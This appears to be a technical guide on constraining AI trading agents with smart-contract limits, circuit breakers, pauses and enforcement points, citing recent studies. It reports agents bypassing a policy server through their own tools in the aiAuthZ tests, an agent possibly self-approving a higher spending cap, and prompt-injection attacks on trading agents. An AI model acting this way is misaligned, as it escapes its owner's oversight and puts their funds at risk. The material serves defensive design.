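A concentration limit can block payments. Suppose the business allows ether to make up at most 50% of the account's value, and the agent has just bought 1,000 USDC worth for an account valued at 2,000 USDC. Paying a supplier 120 USDC would raise ether's share to 1,000 / 1,880, or 53%, so a contract that tested the limit after every action would block the payment. The contract should test the limit only on trades that increase ether's share.

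*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a concentration limit to language models trading on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Six models each received $10,000 of real money on the exchange Kalshi and could put at most 15% of their account's value into any one market. The researchers' own software, not a smart contract, checked each trade against this limit before sending it to the exchange, and measured positions by their cost.

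All six models lost money over 57 days, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. A 15% limit keeps one bad bet from ruining an account but does not prevent a series of bad bets. Losing seven bets in a row, each 15% of the remaining money, would leave 0.85⁷, or 32%, of the original amount. Several markets can also depend on the same thing, such as the price of bitcoin, and a limit on each market does not cap the combined position across them.

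Zhang and colleagues call the 15% limit a compromise. If a model estimates a 90% chance that a contract priced at 60 cents will pay out $1, the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run, gives a bet of (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75% of the account. That bet is sensible only if the estimate is accurate, and the models' losses suggest that theirs often weren't. Under the same limit on another exchange, Polymarket, the models lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks. No group traded without the limit, so the experiment can't show how much money the limit saved.

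Leverage can rise without a new order. An agent with 1,000 USDC of the owner's money behind a 3,000 USDC position has leverage of 3. After a 10% fall in the price, the position is worth 2,700, the owner's money is down to 700, and leverage is 3.9. In general, if the price falls by a fraction d, leverage L becomes

L × (1 − d) / (1 − L × d)

A contract that checks leverage only when the agent trades has to leave room for leverage to rise if the price falls afterward. An owner who wants leverage to stay at or below 3 after a 10% fall would need to cap it at 2.5 when the agent opens the position.

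### Losing 182 USDC through permitted swaps

An agent can lose money without ever breaking a position limit. Imagine that a misled agent exchanges 1,000 USDC for wrapped ether and back again, over and over, and loses 1% on each swap. After 20 swaps it has

1,000 × 0.99²⁰ = 818 USDC

The account swaps only on the permitted exchange, never holds more than 1,000 USDC worth of ether, and pays nothing to strangers.

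The 1% could be a fee, since some pools charge that much. Slippage from the agent's own trades would not cause the loss by itself, because in a constant-product pool without fees, an agent that immediately sells back what it bought recovers its 1,000 USDC exactly. The slippage becomes a permanent loss if other traders move the price back before the agent sells. As Algithami points out, pending transactions are public, which makes sandwich attacks possible. In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys just before the agent does, so that the agent pays more, and sells just afterwards. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, add that even a trader who predicts the price correctly can lose the profit to fees and the order of transactions.

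A **minimum output** is the least an account will accept from a swap, and the swap reverts if the pool delivers less. Orion's *Slippage and Buffer* describes investment vaults that apply this check to every trade. If the check tolerates a loss of 0.5%, 20 swaps that would each lose 1% all fail, but an agent that starts with 1,000 USDC and loses 0.5% on each of 20 swaps still has 905 USDC at the end. The check works well when the price moves after the agent has signed, but poorly when the agent has been misled, because the agent can set the minimum to zero or calculate it from a price that an attacker has already moved.

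**A turnover cap.** The 20 swaps add up to 18,209 USDC of trading, and 1% of that is the whole loss of 182. If the contract caps turnover at 2,000 USDC a day, the agent can swap 1,000 and then 990, and has to stop with 980 left. The daily loss from such swaps is at most

s × V

where s is the largest fraction a trade can lose and V is the cap on turnover. However, the cap only slows the loss. At two swaps a day, the agent is down to 818 USDC on the tenth day.

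Neither check establishes what ether is worth, but a contract can read the price from an independent feed. If ether is at 2,500 USDC, the contract can require at least 0.398 wrapped ether for 1,000 USDC, whatever minimum the agent has chosen. This limits s, the loss on each trade relative to the feed price, to 0.5%. With turnover capped at 2,000 USDC a day, the account can lose at most 10 USDC a day.

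These protections fail if someone manipulates the price feed. If the feed reports 5,000 USDC per ether, the contract requires only 0.199 wrapped ether for 1,000 USDC. A swap that delivers 0.2 passes the check, although the agent has lost half the money. If the contract reads its reference price from the pool where it trades, an attacker can manipulate that price by trading there, as with the dollar budget above. Enzyme's *Advanced Settings* warns that the cost of manipulating a feed varies with the liquidity of the underlying asset, so a feed that was safe when the owner chose it may become cheaper to attack.

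Even without an attacker, a slow price feed can block a sale just when the owner most needs to sell. If the feed still reports 2,500 USDC per ether after the market has fallen to 2,250, the contract requires at least 995 USDC for 0.4 wrapped ether that now sells for 900, so the sale fails.

Enzyme limits the accumulated loss directly. According to Enzyme's *Asset Management*, each fund sets a tolerance, such as 5%. After a trade, the contract adds any slippage to a running total, which shrinks at a constant rate over seven days. For the business, a tolerance of 50 USDC would stop the cycling agent after five swaps, leaving assets worth 951 USDC. The total would then shrink by about 7 USDC a day, so the agent could keep losing about that much each day. Enzyme skips the check for trades through certain approved contracts, which it believes managers can't use to steal from a fund.

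Spark, which moves money between approved lending and trading venues, is designed for the possibility that an attacker may fully control the key that submits its transactions. It relies on slippage limits and rate limits, in effect s and V, to contain the damage. ChainSecurity's *GroveLabs GroveALMController 2 Audit* found errors in both kinds of limit in a modified copy of Spark's contracts. The maximum-slippage check on trades through Uniswap V3 was ineffective, and a mismatch made the contract count some deposits incorrectly against the rate limit. The developers have since resolved both problems.

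### TradeGauntlet

Stricter checks also refuse legitimate orders. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured both effects in a simulated market with an order book, where buy and sell orders wait at stated prices until someone accepts them. They compared three conditions:

- With no gate, traders could place any order within a position limit of 100 lots (a lot is one unit of the asset). This limit applied in the other conditions too.
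- A per-order gate refused orders larger than twice the quantity usually available at the best price. It also refused orders at a third price level on the same side and orders that would trade with the account's own.
- An aggregate gate added a cap on all the account's waiting orders on one side, again at twice the usual quantity.

Waiting orders can influence the price even if nobody accepts them, so the experiment compares ways of limiting them. The per-order gate checks each order separately. With 10 lots usually available, it refuses an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10. The researchers wrote a script that placed six such orders to push the price, traded on the other side, and then cancelled any of the six that were still waiting. In 40 runs, the script gained an average of 22 points with or without the per-order gate, where a point is one price step on one lot. With the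 aggregate gate, which counts waiting orders together, it lost an average of 26 points.

That success depended largely on how the simulated price reacted. The researchers had made the price jump once waiting orders became lopsided beyond a threshold, and the cap kept them below it. When they halved the threshold, the same cap did not reduce the script's advantage. They also tried smoother price reactions, some fitted to Nasdaq data from 2012, and had a program search for profitable patterns of orders. The cap then reduced the best advantage the program found by roughly 40%, and by less when only orders near the best price could move the market.

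To measure how the gates affected trading, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference in price. The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-way trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the gate blocked, 63 broke the rule on price levels, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap. Most of the reduction therefore came from the price-level rule, which is unrelated to the total. Haiku's trading hardly changed, averaging 13.3 lots with no gate, 13.1 with the per-order gate and 14.0 with the aggregate gate.

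With no gate and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. It never did so with the aggregate gate, but that gate is designed to block such orders, so the result is not evidence of better judgement.

The full set of checks refused nothing from three of five scripted traders with legitimate tasks, but it cut a large market maker's volume by 14.1% and a slower one's by 28.2%. An order-rate rule caused most of the large market maker's lost volume. It refused new orders if the account had placed at least 20 orders in the last half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them. Market makers constantly cancel orders to keep their prices current. In one-hour sessions, the large market maker completed 74 lots under the full set of checks, compared with 301 without them. The slower market maker's profit did not change detectably despite its lower volume.

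Nandi and colleagues designed the market, the scripts and the checks themselves, and the sessions with language models lasted only 12 minutes. An agent that swaps against a pool leaves no orders waiting, so the percentages don't apply to the business's account.

### Shrinking orders to fit a changing budget

Fixed limits are the same in a calm market and a crash. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose software between the agent and the exchange that adjusts the limits and shrinks orders to fit them. It treats every order as potentially the work of an attacker, and calculates a budget for it:

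B = B₀ × g × h × q

B₀ is the normal budget, which covers order size, leverage, slippage and order rate. The factor g falls when the market is volatile, hard to trade in or expensive to hold positions in, and h falls when the account has lost money or has little collateral left. The factor q, which depends on trust, falls if the agent uses a plug-in that has a doubtful origin or dangerous powers, or if a monitor reports a prompt injection.

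The software then replaces the order with the closest one that fits the budget. For leverage, it uses the lower of the requested figure and the cap. It can also refuse the order, impose a waiting time or split the order into smaller pieces.

In the paper's example, an agent requests half its normal trading allowance, leverage of 5 and slippage of up to 0.8%. Market conditions are extreme and the plug-in has a low trust score. The software allows 20% of the allowance, leverage of 1 and slippage of 0.3%, followed by a two-minute wait. It multiplies the normal leverage cap of 3 by a market factor of ⅓ and a trust factor of ½, then raises the result from 0.5 to 1. The market factor alone would have given 1, so the low trust score didn't affect leverage, but it did reduce the order's size from 50% of the allowance to 20%.

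Shrinking an order can create a risk that refusing it would not. An agent might buy ether and sell an equal amount of ether futures so that the two positions cancel out. If the software cuts only the second order, to a fifth of its size, the account remains exposed to price changes on 80% of the ether.

Borjigin and colleagues tested the system on recorded prices of bitcoin and ether futures from September to December 2025, with simulated trades and attacks:

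| Protection | Largest fall in account value from a peak | Attack attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% |
| Fixed limits and a stop-loss | 11.8% | 88.5% |
| Budget adjusted to market and account | 3.3% | 76.0% |
| Full system, including trust | 3.2% | 72.8% |

Fixed limits accounted for about four-fifths of the reduction in losses, and the trust scores added almost nothing. The simulated strategy lost money on average with and without the full system, so any software that made its trades smaller would have reduced the losses. The paper reports that the full system blocked no legitimate orders, but this measure leaves out orders that the software shrank instead of refusing.

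Nearly three-quarters of the attacks got through. Borjigin and colleagues attribute this mainly to harmful orders that technically followed the rules or fell close to the boundary between market states, and to a preference for shrinking orders over blocking them. When they searched for good settings, they accepted any that let through no more than 80% of attacks. Three of the five authors work for the trading company True Trading. Nobody has repeated the test with real orders.

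### Which checks fit inside a contract

Limits on the position in one token, minimum output, turnover and order count cost little in network fees to enforce, because the contract needs only a few stored numbers and the amounts in the trade. Checking a trade against an independent price also requires a call to a price feed. A concentration limit costs more to enforce because the contract has to look up a balance and a price for every asset. Enzyme allows at most 20 positions in a fund and warns that network fees rise with the number of assets held.

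A contract can check leverage if the lender or exchange keeps its records on the same blockchain. If the exchange has its own blockchain, as Hyperliquid does, the exchange or outside software has to apply the limit. Outside software is also the practical choice for measuring volatility over many hours, rating plug-ins or following an order book.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes how DX Terminal Pro, where language-model agents traded with real money, split its controls between a smart contract and software outside the blockchain. The contract let the agents' operator submit swaps but not withdraw funds or change settings. The software checked position limits, slippage and balances before it submitted a trade.

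An owner can combine the two kinds of check by storing a fixed ceiling in the contract and letting outside software supply a lower limit. The contract applies whichever is smaller. If the ceiling is 1,000 USDC, the software might reduce the business's position limit to 300 when the market is volatile. An attacker who took over the software could set its limit to a million, but the contract would still block any purchase that took the position above 1,000. The attacker could also block all purchases by setting the limit to zero, so the contract should let the agent sell regardless of the limit.

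## Circuit breakers, pauses and freezes

The limits described so far check each action separately. An account can stay within all of them and still lose a little money on every permitted swap, or hold ether while its price falls. So the owner also needs a way to stop the agent, or at least to stop it from taking new risks.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Developers use several words for this almost interchangeably, although the differences matter to the owner:

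| | Who triggers it | What stops | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rule, when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | Whatever the rule covers, such as trading | The owner's approval or a waiting time |
| Pause | A guardian or the owner | Everything the agent does | The owner's approval |
| Freeze | A guardian or the owner | Everything, including the owner's withdrawals | A second key as well as the owner's, or a deadline |
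| Revocation | The owner | One key or permission, permanently | A new key or permission |

A guardian is a party that may pause or freeze the account but not spend from it. It could be a colleague, a security firm or a monitoring program with its own key. A circuit breaker is a trigger that can set off a pause or a freeze.

The business's circuit breaker stops trading after a loss of 5% of 2,000 USDC, or 100 USDC. To measure the loss, the contract takes the money the owner put in, subtracts payments to suppliers, and compares the result with what the account now holds. Suppose the agent has paid a supplier 120 USDC and bought 0.4 wrapped ether for 1,000. When ether falls to 2,250 USDC, the account holds 880 USDC and ether worth 900:

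loss = 2,000 − 120 − (880 + 900) = 100

The contract can't run by itself, so after the price falls, this breaker doesn't trip until the agent next tries to act or an outside program calls the contract to check.

Reverting a trade can also keep the breaker from tripping. Suppose the account has lost 96 USDC and the agent attempts a swap that would lose another 10, enough to trip the breaker. If the contract reverts the whole request, it erases any record that the breaker tripped, and the agent can try again. The contract could instead complete the swap and then stop trading, which would bring the total loss to 106 USDC. Or it could undo only the swap and keep the record, which takes more careful programming.

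### The states of an account

Stopping all trading at a loss of 100 USDC would not stop the loss, because the account still holds 0.4 wrapped ether. If the price went on falling to 2,000 USDC, the loss would double while the agent was unable to sell. The breaker should therefore put the account in a reduce-only state, in which the agent may sell ether but not buy it. The business's account could have five states:

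| State | What the agent may do | What the owner may do | Who can put the account in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Anything within its limits | Anything | The owner |
| Reduce-only | Sell ether and pay the two suppliers | Anything | The circuit breaker, the guardian or the owner |
| Paused | Nothing | Anything | The guardian or the owner |
| Frozen | Nothing | Nothing until the freeze ends | The guardian or the owner |
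| Closed | Nothing, permanently | Withdraw what is left | The owner, unless the account is frozen |

The guardian and the breaker can only make the state stricter. The owner can relax it, except during a freeze, and the agent can't relax it.

A freeze is useful mainly when someone may have stolen the owner's key. A pause would not stop the thief, because it still lets anyone with that key withdraw the money. The owner's key alone must not be enough to lift a freeze, since the thief has it too. The contract can require a second key kept elsewhere, or let the freeze end after a fixed time. When the freeze ends, the account should return to the paused state so that the agent doesn't start again before someone has found out what happened.

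### The loss before a halt takes effect

Let θ be the loss that sets off an alarm, r the rate of loss, and t the time from the moment the account reaches θ until the halt takes effect. If the rate is constant, the total loss is

L = θ + r × t

up to the most that the agent can lose. Suppose a misled agent swaps 1,000 USDC back and forth, makes two swaps a minute and loses 1% on each, which comes to about 20 USDC a minute. The threshold is 100 USDC. If it takes five minutes to detect the loss, confirm it and stop the agent, the account loses 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 USDC, twice the threshold.

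With the same delay, the owner could keep the total loss to 100 USDC only by setting the threshold at zero, which would trigger the alarm at the slightest loss. Slowing the loss works better. Under the turnover cap of 2,000 USDC a day described above, the same swaps would lose at most 20 USDC a day, so even a five-hour delay would add little to the loss.

The five minutes might consist of

- up to one minute until the monitoring program next reads the balances and the price,
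- three minutes for a person to read the alert and decide that the loss is real, and
- one minute to sign the pause and get it into a block.

When the guardian sends a pause, requests the agent has already sent can still take effect first. Pending transactions are usually public, so a thief with the agent key may also see the pause before it takes effect and offer a higher fee to have their own transaction processed first.

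Other permissions keep working during the pause. An exchange can still draw USDC under an existing approval and fill open orders. A permit that the agent has signed but nobody has submitted is easier to stop, because the account's code can reject the signature during the pause. The owner should cancel the approvals and open orders as soon as the pause takes effect.

ICON Foundation's *ICON Network* (2026) describes an attack on 27 August 2026 that exploited a flaw in a contract, which accepted the same signed withdrawal messages repeatedly. The attacker replayed two messages 1,492 times in 20 minutes and took 119.9 million ICX, the network's token. Blocking new signatures would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker reused existing ones.

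A permit also let a thief escape a freeze on the blockchain Sonic in November 2025. Merhej, Lei and Gingu (2026), in *The Notorious Bug Digest #6*, explain that Sonic's team replaced the code of the thief's account and set the account's balance of the network's own currency to zero, so that it couldn't pay fees. But signing a permit requires no fee, so the thief signed one for the stolen tokens, and a second account submitted it and withdrew them. According to Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, 78.5% of the money was lost. Merhej and colleagues recommend placing freezes in the token contract, which an agent's owner usually doesn't control.

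### How fast halts have been and how much they saved

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents on blockchains from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 in which someone intervened. Most involved exchanges, lending services or whole networks, and none of the cases they describe involved an agent account. The table adds what the business would lose if it took as long to stop the misled agent, with the same threshold and rate of loss:

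| Who could order the halt | Cases | Typical time | Loss in the example | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 700 USDC | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| An appointed committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 1,300–1,900 USDC | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | All 2,000 USDC | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

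"Success" appears to be the share of the money at risk that someone blocked or recovered. The slowest method, voting, has the best score because it often dealt with money that was already out of the thief's reach. After a theft on the network Sui, for example, the computers that run the network blocked $162 million by refusing to process the attacker's transactions, and a vote then decided what to do with the money. A business that has lost 2,000 USDC can't expect a network to hold such a vote.

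Elem and Talmon measure delay from the first credible alert. Any loss before that alert must be added to the loss during the delay shown in the table, just as θ is added to r × t.

Most halts also saved less than the averages suggest. Halts that covered a whole service or network had an average success of 40.4% but a median of 10.0%. Halts limited to one feature or to particular accounts had an average of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%. The narrower halts were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. These cases give little sign that stopping everything protects more money than a narrower halt.

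The 52 interventions protected about $1.6 billion in total. That amount includes money recovered later by other means, so it is not an estimate of what pauses alone saved. The paper's much larger figure of $7.51 billion is the total loss in 130 cases where someone intervened, not the amount saved.

Many services have been much slower to pause. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) found that 87 of 183 attacked services had a pause function. Of these, 51 used it within 48 hours of the attack, and only one within the first hour. Halts may have become faster since then, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Elem and Talmon chose cases with well-documented interventions.

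### The Balancer exploit

On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in the exchange Balancer and drained more than $100 million on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The error was in two versions of one type of pool, v5 and v6. Balancer could still pause the v6 pools but could no longer pause the v5 pools.

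The difference was deliberate. Balancer had traditionally allowed pauses only for the first six months, so that nobody could interfere with a pool after that. The six months ran from the launch of the factory, the contract that creates pools, so nobody could ever pause a pool created from a factory older than that. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's members, introduced the v6 pools with a four-year pause window. It pointed out that being able to pause all the affected pools would have prevented the losses in a hack the year before. The proposal also planned to stop the creation of v5 pools, but existing ones stayed in use.

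Rekt's *Balancer* gives a timeline of the attack. At 07:46 UTC the security firm Hypernative detected abnormal trades. Within 20 minutes its emergency controls had triggered, and a minute later Balancer had paused all the v6 pools it could. Nobody could pause the v5 pools, and SecurityWeek reports that most of the attack hit them. About 35 minutes after the first alert, another security firm put the loss at $70.8 million. The first copycat, who could read the method from a contract the original attacker had published, attacked 53 minutes after the alert.

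The pause protected $19.3 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The $45.7 million "recovered" in the headline includes this sum, although it had never left the pools. The $121.1 million total seems to include it too, because subtracting $45.7 million leaves the $75.4 million that AMBCrypto says the attackers still held. Rekt cites an estimate of $128 million for the total.

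A pause after 21 minutes could not have interrupted the main attack. Check Point Research found that the attacker carried out most of it while deploying a contract, which made more than 65 small swaps during deployment. The swaps all belonged to one transaction, so nobody could intervene between them. The pause could protect only pools that the attacker or the copycats had not yet reached. Comparing the two generations of pools also does not isolate the effect of the pause, because the pools may have differed in size and in how attractive they were to attack first.

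Berachain, a network whose exchange used Balancer's code, halted about two hours after the exploit began. This stopped every payment on the network, including payments unrelated to the exchange. White hats, hackers who intervene to protect users, rescued $12.86 million on Berachain.

### Halting without waiting for a person

A contract can enforce a limit without delay, within the same transaction that would break it. According to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts*, Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed ERC-7265, a 2023 draft standard for services that hold many people's money. Each service sets a limit on how much of each asset can leave in a given time. FXStreet's *DeFi researchers propose ERC 7265 to tackle massive exploits like Poly Network* reports that the contract can stop withdrawals above the limit, or delay them and hold the money in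 temporary custody.

A lending service might hold 1,000,000 USDC and let at most 10% leave in an hour. If 90,000 has already been withdrawn that hour and a thief asks for another 30,000, the contract can refuse, or it can set the 30,000 aside until someone has examined the request. The limit stops the thief from taking everything in one transaction, but the thief can still take another 10% every hour if nobody responds, so it mainly gives people time to respond. In The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, Bank said that most of the funds could then be recovered, but this depends on someone acting in that time.

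An agent account already has a budget, so an outflow limit would mainly serve as a second check. The business's agent may pay out at most 200 USDC a day, so it could spend two days' budgets, or 400 USDC, within an hour that spans midnight. If more than 400 USDC left for other addresses within an hour, not counting trades, the budget would have failed and the account should pause. However, the account could count only payments made through its own code, so the limit would miss USDC that a stranger withdraws using an old approval.

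*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes automatic halts for a marketplace where agents with different owners work on shared tasks. Software called the Guardian checks an agent's work with two anomaly scores before the agent gets paid. If it detects a problem, it stops the suspect work without waiting for a person. Humans set the thresholds, and the agents can't change them. Ruan and Zhang call these halts freezes, but they are closer to a circuit breaker that pauses one task. Because the halt comes before payment, the money is still there, which is a clear advantage over the Balancer pause. The listed aims of their experiment, with 50 to 1,000 agents, concern cooperation and rule-making, so it may reveal little about how often the Guardian stops honest work.

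*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard for agent wallets that now has final status, recommends "active containment mechanisms" but defines no function that pauses or freezes an account. It lists halts based on thresholds among its open questions. The interface lets the wallet register a policy with an expiry date and revoke it. Unless the developer has added a pause, an owner who wants to stop an agent for an afternoon must revoke its policy and register another one later.

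One requirement in ERC-8196 works like a circuit breaker. Before each action, the wallet must look up the agent's risk score and refuse the action if the score exceeds the maximum set in the policy. With a maximum of 20, an agent whose score rose from 15 to 25 would have to stop until its score fell to 20 or below. Whoever produces the scores can therefore halt the agent, even if it has done nothing wrong.

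### False alarms and deliberate ones

Any automatic rule will sometimes stop an honest agent. If a price feed mistakenly reports ether at 2,000 USDC instead of 2,500, the business's 0.4 wrapped ether seems to have lost 200 USDC and the breaker trips. The contract could wait a minute for a second reading, but if the account were really losing 20 USDC a minute, the delay would cost the business 20 USDC.

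Elem and Talmon weigh the costs and benefits of a halting power with a formula for its expected cost:

C + Σ p × (t × r + B)

The sum covers the possible kinds of incident. For each kind, p is its probability and r is its rate of loss. t is the time to halt, and B is the disruption the halt causes. C is the burden of giving anyone the power to halt, which the owner bears even if no incident occurs. Elem and Talmon concede that nobody can measure B and C with much confidence.

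The formula has no separate term for false alarms, but an owner can estimate their effect. In the example, waiting three minutes for a person to confirm a real incident costs 60 USDC. If an unnecessary halt costs the business 15 USDC in late fees and missed trades, waiting is worthwhile when it prevents more than four unnecessary halts for every real incident. When money is being lost faster, it is better to halt first and investigate afterwards.

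An attacker can also set off a halt on purpose. In the lending service above, a customer with 100,000 USDC on deposit can withdraw it all at once, use up the hour's limit and leave everyone else waiting. This costs the customer only a network fee. Elem and Talmon cite the danger of malicious triggering as one reason the stablecoin service MakerDAO, now called Sky, found its emergency shutdown hard to maintain and has since removed it.

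A stranger can't withdraw from the business's account, but might trip its breaker by manipulating the price it reads or misleading the agent into losing 100 USDC. This would do more damage if the breaker then sold the account's ether automatically, because an attacker who had pushed the price down could buy the ether cheaply. An attacker would gain much less from tripping a breaker that only blocks new purchases.

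### Leaving exits open

A freeze is most dangerous when the account has a leveraged position. Suppose 1,000 USDC of the owner's money backs a 3,000 USDC position when the guardian freezes everything for two days. If the price falls by 20%, the owner loses 600 USDC and can't sell or add collateral. If the owner had been able to close the position after a 5% fall, the loss would have been 150 USDC. A fall of one third would wipe out the full 1,000 USDC, though the exchange would probably close the position before then.

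The contract can still allow certain actions during a freeze, such as closing a position, repaying a debt or adding collateral from the owner's other account. The proceeds must stay in the frozen account. A thief could misuse any of these actions. With the owner's key, he could close a position at a terrible price by trading with himself, so the contract should still check the price against an independent feed. The owner has to decide in advance whether the contract should block closing if that feed also fails, which would leave the position stuck, or allow it and risk a thief selling the position too cheaply.

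Services that hold other people's money can also let users withdraw during a pause. Users can still withdraw from a paused Balancer pool, although they can't trade there. Curve, another exchange, has an emergency committee that can stop certain payments but can't block deposits or withdrawals.

### Guardians who misuse or lose their power

Someone who steals a guardian's key can't spend the money. If the guardian may only pause the account, the thief can stop the agent until the owner appoints another guardian, but the owner can still pay the bills directly. If the guardian may also freeze the account, the thief can lock the owner out and demand a ransom. The money could also get stuck if the guardian dies or loses the key during a freeze. The business has only 2,000 USDC in the account and keeps the owner's key away from the agent, so it may reasonably do without a freeze.

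An owner who lets a guardian freeze the account can limit how long each freeze lasts. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes a "safe pause" for tokens, which stops all transactions but ends automatically after a set time. The administrators must then wait before they can pause transactions again. If an account used this design with a three-day limit and a seven-day wait, a hostile guardian could block it for at most three days in every ten. Without the wait, the guardian could start a new freeze as soon as the old one ended.

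Because of the waiting period, a thief with the owner's key could provoke a false alarm, wait out the three-day freeze and empty the account during the seven days in which nobody can freeze it again. The owner therefore has to replace the stolen key during the freeze, and the contract must allow this with the second key. If it takes five days to establish who the real owner is, a three-day freeze is too short.

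Balancer's v6 pools have a looser deadline. A pause still in force when the four-year window closes in February 2028 can last up to six more months and then ends permanently. But before the window closes, an authorised person can lift a pause and impose it again in a single transaction, which restarts its time limit. *Payload PR* warns that someone could pressure Balancer's members to pause the pools and remove everyone else's right to reopen them.

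Many designs make it easier to halt than to resume. The proposal gave Balancer's emergency group permission to pause v6 pools, but not the separate permission needed to reopen them. The business could let one person pause the agent but require both the owner and an accountant to restart it. If the accountant is away for a week, the agent stays idle, but the owner can still pay the suppliers. During a freeze, the same rule would also delay those payments until the accountant could sign.

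Elem and Talmon recommend that guardians lose their powers unless the people they serve periodically renew those powers. They also recommend that a service's power to pause end only after the service has passed specific security tests, because a fixed expiry date can arrive while the code still has an undiscovered fault, as happened with Balancer's v5 pools. An agent account can use a simpler rule and keep the power to pause for as long as any agent key works.

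## Who can change the limits, and where they are enforced

A daily budget of 200 USDC restrains the business's agent only as long as the agent can't turn it into a budget of 2,000. The argument for relying on any limit has three premises about the agent:

1. It can't change the limit.
2. It can't act around the place that checks the limit.
3. It can't obtain the approval that changes the limit.

If all three are true and the rule has no mistakes, the agent cannot exceed the limit, whatever it has read or decided. If any of the three is false, the agent can exceed the limit.

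An agent that can lower its own budget but not raise it is still bound by the limit, so the agent only needs to be prevented from loosening the limit. It must also be unable to change what the limit measures. If it can reset the record of past spending, it never reaches a cap of 200 USDC, and if it can choose the price feed, it can make a dollar budget allow any amount of spending.

Agents do sometimes bypass a check. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected a policy server to two programs that run AI agents. When the programs' own tools for files, web pages and system commands were left on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the server. If a wallet's signing key were on the agent's own machine, the agent could likewise sign a payment that the server had rejected. A contract is harder to bypass because tokens at its address can move only through its own calls or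 through the approvals and permits described earlier.

Secure approval depends on people and devices as well as code. An agent that can use its owner's approval channel could approve a higher spending cap for itself, a risk that *I-HITL* (2026) examines. Owners should therefore confirm changes using a device and accounts that the agent can't use.

### Five places to check a rule

| Enforcement point | Whom or what the owner must trust | What a compromise yields | Rules it can express |
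|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model, at every request | Everything the agent key allows | Anything the owner can put into words |
| The agent's own software | Its developer, and everything else on that machine | Everything the agent key allows | Any test a program can run, including on the conversation |
| A separate policy server | Whoever runs the server | Everything the keys and passwords on the server allow | The same, and also who gave the agent its instructions |
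| The wallet provider's server | The provider | Whatever the provider can sign, possibly for every customer | Amounts, recipients, prices and totals across blockchains |
| The contract | Its code, the blockchain, and whoever can replace the code | Everything in the account, if the attacker can replace the code | Tests on calls, balances and other data on the same blockchain |

A prompt can tell the agent to pay only for goods that the business ordered, which a contract can't check unless someone records the orders on the blockchain. But the agent may misread the prompt, forget earlier payments or follow a stranger's instructions instead.

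Ordinary software applies a rule the same way each time. Kodathala objects to running this software in the same process as the agent, because an attacker who takes over the process also takes over the check. That matters less if the attacker can only mislead the model and the model has no tool that can alter the checking software. Kodathala did not directly compare a separate server with the leading in-process defences, so the experiments don't show how much safety the server adds.

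Software that checks a request before signing can also simulate it and judge the whole result. *Proof-Gated Signing* calculates the "unexplained loss", L, which is the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that comes back and any payments to approved payees. A request must satisfy two conditions:

L ≤ sV + f

W + L ≤ W_max

V is the value leaving the wallet, excluding approved payments. The wallet may lose a fraction s of V plus a small fixed allowance, f. W is the total loss so far in the session, and W_max is the most the owner accepts. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 120 USDC and exchanges 1,000 USDC for ether worth 990 USDC. The unexplained loss is 1,120 − 990 − 120 = 10 USDC. With s at 0.5% and f at 1 USDC, the limit is 6 USDC, so the software refuses the request. With s at 1%, the limit is 11 USDC, and the request passes unless it takes the session's total loss over W_max.

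### aiAuthZ, a separate policy server

Kodathala designed aiAuthZ for agents that receive instructions from several people, some of whom may pretend to be the owner. It works as follows:

1. The user's software signs each message to the agent with a secret key that only the user and the server have. The signature covers the user's identity, the conversation, the content, the time and a random number.
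2. The server rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the random number has appeared before or the time falls outside a window of 300 seconds.
3. To use a tool, the agent's software sends the server the request and the ID of the latest verified message.
4. The server looks up who sent that message and checks whether that person's role permits the tool. It then checks the details, such as the recipient or web address, and how often the agent has used the tool.
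5. The server records its decision and allows or refuses the request.

The agent has no password for the server, so it can't read or rewrite the policy.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models, five times each, and counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous request at least once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. No attack got past the server with any model. Kodathala concedes that this is expected, since the policy forbids anyone but the owner to use these tools, but it means an owner's protection need not depend on which model they choose.

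A comparison on nine attack cases says more about what the server adds. A policy that examined only the requested action blocked four of them, while the full system blocked all nine. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. (Kodathala wrote a simplified version of the simpler policy for this test and did not run the existing product it imitates.)

A contract has the same weakness as the simpler policy, because it can check which key signed a request but not who asked the agent to make it. If the business's agent takes instructions from both the owner and customers, the contract can't accept a payment when the owner orders it and refuse the same payment when a customer does.

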